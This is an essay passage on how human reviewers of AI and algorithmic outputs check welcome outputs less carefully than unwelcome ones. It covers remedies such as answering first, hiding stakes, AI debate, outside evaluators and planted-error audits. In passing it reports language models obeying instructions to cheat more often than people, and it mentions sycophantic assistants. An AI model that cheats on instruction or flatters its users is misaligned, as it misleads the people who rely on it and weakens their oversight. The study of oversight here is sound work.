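Ben Green, who worked with Chen on the experiments on risk scores and race, argues that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the required oversight. In his view, the policies still make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to front-line staff. In the Loomis case, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing partly because they were free to disagree with it. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to seek public approval before adopting the algorithm.

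Kahn (2025) warns in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in the loop of a military system can create a false sense of security. Selective reviewers could make this problem harder to notice. If officials approve everything, their records will show that they aren't really checking the outputs. But a selective reviewer rejects many outputs and can defend each rejection, so her record looks like evidence of careful work.

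In this model, misplaced confidence in reviewers could outweigh the benefit of review. Suppose an agency will tolerate 100 uncaught errors a year, and an audit with equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome errors finds that its reviewers catch 55 percent. The agency might then accept a system that makes 222 errors a year, since it expects 45 percent of them, or 100, to get through. If 90 percent of the errors turn out to be welcome, the reviewers will catch only 35 percent, and 144 will get through. A system that made 100 errors a year would have left fewer uncaught, even with no reviewers.

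This result holds only if the agency lowers its standards because it has reviewers. If it would have used the same system without them, catching 35 percent of errors is better than catching none, provided the reviewers do not reject too many correct outputs. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight altogether and cite cases in which people caught a system's errors. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistaken risk scores. But the bail judges made poor overrides, so an agency cannot assume that its own reviewers help.

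Human reviewers may also deter misuse, because anyone planning it has to consider that a reviewer might refuse to go along. In research by Köbis and colleagues, human agents refused instructions to cheat more often than language models did. This offers some indirect support, since those people were carrying out instructions, not reviewing an AI's work. A reviewer who wants the same result as the person misusing the system would provide little deterrence.

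Another defence is that oversight makes someone responsible. Kahn notes that militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when planes crash, and expects them to write similar rules for autonomous systems. Responsibility does not always require direct control. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer handles the launch more safely, but they remain responsible for the aircraft.

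An organisation can also name a responsible person without giving her a meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no such choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than those who did.

A reviewer who checks welcome outputs less thoroughly has less of an excuse for missing errors. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, she is responsible for a missed error if she had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it, even if she was careless because she wanted the output to be right. Holding her responsible could encourage her to check welcome outputs more thoroughly. But Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can discourage people from overriding a system, for example if they have to write a report each time they do.

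## What makes reviewers less selective?

Holding reviewers responsible is one of several ways to get them to check welcome outputs as carefully as unwelcome ones. Researchers have tested most of these methods as ways to stop people from following wrong advice in general, which a method can do without making reviewers less selective. For example, a reviewer might go from catching 80 percent of unwelcome errors and 30 percent of welcome ones to catching 90 and 40 percent. She lets fewer errors through, but most of those she misses still favour the result she wants.

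### Answering before seeing the output

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's has to look at the evidence herself. She also can't persuade herself later that she agreed with the AI all along.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases. An AI's estimate of the defendant's guilt matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half of the participants judged each case before they saw the estimate, and the rest judged it afterwards. In this experiment and a second one, the wrong estimate reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging the case. Governments usually show officials the AI's answer first. Officials who use RisCanvi, a Catalan system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, see its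 prediction and then confirm or change it. These officials disagree with the prediction only 3.2 percent of the time, according to Agudo and colleagues.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) found a drawback in radiology. Participants who recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Similarly, *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews often didn't change the opinions of people who had already read the reviews.

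Answering before seeing the AI's output could make a reviewer more selective. A manager who hopes for high sales will probably write down a high forecast, and she then has to defend it when the AI's forecast is low. But in Green and Chen's follow-up, answering first greatly reduced the racial gap in how people used risk scores. Those participants had no preferred answer, so the result may not apply to people who do.

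It may be safer to record the checks in advance instead of the answer. In the earlier example, staff who reran only failed safety tests raised a dangerous model's chance of passing from 10 to 27 percent. Suppose they had committed to three runs whatever happened, and to following the majority:

probability that the dangerous model passes = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 3%

The staff can want the launch as much as before, because the rule no longer lets them decide when to stop. (The calculation still assumes that the runs are independent.)

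A reviewer who does record an answer should keep it from the AI. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published medical cases to 21 versions of language models. When the researchers added the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis, 14 of the 21 listed the correct diagnosis significantly less often. The rate for GPT-4o fell by almost 30 percentage points, while some newer models barely changed. If a model repeats a doctor's mistake, she could take it for independent support. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

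### Hiding what the reviewer stands to gain

Some forensic laboratories keep details such as a suspect's confession from examiners until they have compared the fingerprints. An examiner who hears about the confession first knows which answer the police expect but has learned nothing about the prints, even if the confession is true.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2020) tested a related idea in *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?*, an experiment without AI, with 8,923 people. Each person advised a client to choose one of two products. One had a 60 percent chance of paying $2. The other's chance was either 80 or 40 percent, and the adviser saw the result of one random draw from it. The adviser earned a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular product, which was often not the one the draw favoured.

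In one experiment, researchers varied the order in which advisers saw their commission and the evidence. When the two conflicted, 79 percent of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the evidence first, even though everyone knew both before deciding. Showing both at once worked no better than showing the commission first, so advisers apparently needed to judge the evidence before they knew which product paid them.

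The researchers then let other advisers choose whether to see the evidence or their commission first. Among finance and legal professionals, who could choose for free, 55 percent chose the evidence. To measure how strong such preferences were, the researchers charged some online workers a third of their commission for one of the two orders. In one group, 30 percent paid to see the evidence first, and in another, 41 percent paid to see the commission first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia describe choosing to see the evidence first as limiting one's own belief distortion, and choosing to see the commission first as enabling it. Although the 41 percent gave up part of their commission to see it only a few seconds sooner, some of them may just have been curious about it.

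An optional safeguard would tend to miss the people who most need it, because advisers who acted more selfishly in a separate task were also more likely to want to see the commission first. A compulsory safeguard could still reach them. When the researchers overruled some advisers' choices at random, those who had asked to see the commission first but were shown the evidence first recommended the product that paid the commission 9.8 percentage points less often.

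The method works only if the reviewer doesn't already know which conclusion she wants. It couldn't have worked for Krafton's chief executive, who already knew about the $192 million payment. But an AI company could ask staff to judge test transcripts without saying whether they came from the model awaiting release or an older one. A detective could likewise compare a suspect's photograph with the video before learning that software had called it a match.

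### Having to justify the decision

Someone who expects to explain her decision may look for its weak points before anyone else does. However, Kunda's theory suggests that she may instead put the extra effort into justifying the decision.

The experiments offer little support for either. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. In *Check the box!*, 93 people, most of them students, used an AI dashboard to shortlist job applicants. One group was told that they were responsible for the selection and would have to give their reasons, but they checked the dashboard's assessments no more than the control group did. A warning that similar systems make errors had a partial effect. With about 31 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *Check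 the box!* also cites earlier research in which people who were responsible for their overall performance checked more and made better decisions.

None of this research concerned selective adherence. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat proposed to study it by repeating their experiment on dismissing teachers and telling some participants beforehand that they would be accountable. Their abstract gives no results. There may also be little bias for accountability to remove, because in the original experiment the gap among citizens who saw an algorithm's score was only one percentage point. By the standard formula, a study would need about 15,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small, and more to show that accountability had closed it.

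It also matters which decisions people have to justify. A hospital could ask doctors for reasons in a random sample of all cases, rather than only when they override the AI. Fear of public blame may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran survey experiments about judges on three representative American samples and found no support for the blame effects ethicists had worried about, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm. An employee's manager could be less forgiving than the public, and a manager who wants the same result as the employee will not ask hard questions about it.

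### Prompts to think, and explanations

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues popularised "cognitive forcing functions", which are features that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by making people answer before they see the AI's advice. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. The paper reports that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants did not perform best with the designs they trusted and preferred. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy thinking hard.

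Later work has kept this idea, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload people and make them perform worse. Prompts may also be less effective than teaching. In an early study that *Check the box!* describes, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system outperformed those who were only reminded to verify it.

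Even when a prompt appears on every output, a reviewer may still examine unwelcome outputs more carefully than welcome ones. If she likes an output, she can answer "Have you considered the alternatives?" in a second without considering any. Showing "Are you sure?" only when she overrides the AI could even widen the gap, because she already examines unwelcome outputs. A prompt that appears when she accepts an output unusually fast would be better targeted, though none of these studies tried it.

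Explanations often don't help reviewers, even though seeing the AI's reasoning gives them a chance to find the fault in it. Haduong and Smith found that adding explanations increased over-reliance when people had to spot fake hotel reviews. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending.

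Showing people the underlying evidence might work better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more (r = 0.26), while those who used the evidence more reported relying on it less (r = −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". That comment suggests that distrust sent people to the evidence, and not the other way round. A selective reviewer feels such distrust mainly when an output is unwelcome. For a welcome one, a fluent explanation supplies the justification she was looking for. (A label that names the source as an AI is no substitute, since it gave people no protection from advice to lie in the die-roll experiment.)

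### Arguing the other side

The remedy that most directly targets selective checking comes from a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. They asked people with strong views on the death penalty to assess studies of it. They told some of them to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study as highly if its results had pointed the other way. This made them less biased, while an instruction to be fair and impartial did not.

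The approach may also work on professionals. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report such a result in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*. But people can show confirmation bias without wanting a particular conclusion to be true, and the analysts were not reviewing AI outputs. *Evidence for enhanced bias-control when using AI recommendations*, an ongoing study of motivated reasoning, suggests that people who expect AI advice to be biased may also control their own biases better, but so far it has only initial results from one online experiment.

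"What would I have checked if the AI had given the opposite answer?" is a good question for reviewers to ask about any output, welcome or unwelcome. "Why might the AI be wrong?" is a good question about a welcome output, but it invites a selective reviewer to find more fault with an unwelcome one.

Two AI systems can also argue the two sides for her. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They gave a first answer and then either questioned two AI debaters or questioned a single AI adviser, which had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. The percentages of correct answers were:

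| Judges | Debate: before and after | Single adviser: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both improved by about 7 points after a debate. The paper's summary gives the benefit of debate as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics because it compares final accuracy after a debate with final accuracy after hearing a single adviser, and the single adviser misled mainstream judges. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Only 49 percent of judges who started out right still had the right answer after the adviser argued for a wrong one.

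Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern for little-known scientific and technological topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028) but did not improve after a session with a single adviser. The gain came from a low starting point, and with roughly 90 judges in the debate condition, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. Combining the votes of several judges, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

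Carro and colleagues found mixed results from letting an AI judge the debate, which an organisation might do to avoid the influence of human wishes. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, but that drop could be due to chance.

Debate therefore looks useful for people with mistaken beliefs. Its effect on people who want a particular answer is unknown, because judges in both experiments gained nothing from a particular side winning. In a debate, a manager who wants to launch a product would hear the case against it, which a sycophantic assistant wouldn't give her, but she would still decide which side won.

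### Reviewers with nothing to gain

Most of these remedies try to limit the effects of a reviewer's wish for a particular result, but leave the wish in place. The alternative is to change what the reviewer gains. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that users are only partly to blame for over-reliance, because the usual arrangements for AI-assisted decisions reward the wrong behaviour. An organisation could pay reviewers the same whether they accept or reject an output, or bring in outsiders with no stake in the result. Such outsiders are also less likely to miss the errors that staff miss when they all hope for the same result.

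Two AI companies have recently given outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights. OpenAI described agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

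Evaluators still have motives of their own under either arrangement. They may want to avoid offending the company so that they keep their access, or they may want to become known for finding dangers. These motives at least differ from those of staff who want to launch. The limits on publication matter most when a finding is urgent, because a delayed report could appear after the release it concerns.

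Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR's main power is to publish. Even if an evaluator looks hard for faults, when she cannot stop a release she depends on company staff, or outsiders who read the report, to act on what she finds.

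### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are selective by planting errors in the work they review. An old example of this method is *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, which describes students who monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and participants followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew the instruments contradicting it were always accurate. They had no reason to welcome any of the six instructions, so the test measured only automation bias.

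An auditor needs errors in both directions to measure selectivity. *Check the box!* came close, because its dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one in each task. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants looked at tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and either accepted or flagged the values that an AI had extracted. An auditor could easily plant pairs of errors in such a task, one that makes a company's emissions 20 percent too low, which reviewers who work for the company would welcome, and one that makes them 20 percent too high.

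The two kinds must be equally hard to spot, so the auditor should also give them to people with no stake. Suppose a company audits the review of its own safety tests and gets these invented results:

| Reviewers | Caught errors that opposed a launch | Caught errors that favoured a launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who gain from a launch | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| People with nothing to gain | 80% | 72% | 8 points |

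The second row suggests that errors favouring a launch were a little harder to find, or that everyone expected good results. The stake might explain the remaining 12 points, but so could staff's greater faith in the model, unless the company assigned the stake at random.

The auditor should also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected every unwelcome output would catch all the unwelcome errors, and only her rejections of correct outputs would reveal the problem. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before anybody acts on them.

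Smaller biases take more errors to detect. For catch rates of 80 and 30 percent, an auditor needs about 12 errors of each kind by the standard formula, few enough to test one person. For 80 and 71 percent, the gap that Thaler's experiment suggested, the auditor needs about 355 of each kind. Few reviewers could check that many without the audit taking up most of their working time, so the auditor would have to pool results from a whole team and could not tell which members were selective.

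Reviewers who know that an audit is planting errors in AI outputs will probably check more carefully, so the audit is a poor guide to how they worked before. Airports use this effect when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. If reviewers know that some of the planted errors will be ones they would like to believe, they have a reason to check welcome outputs too.
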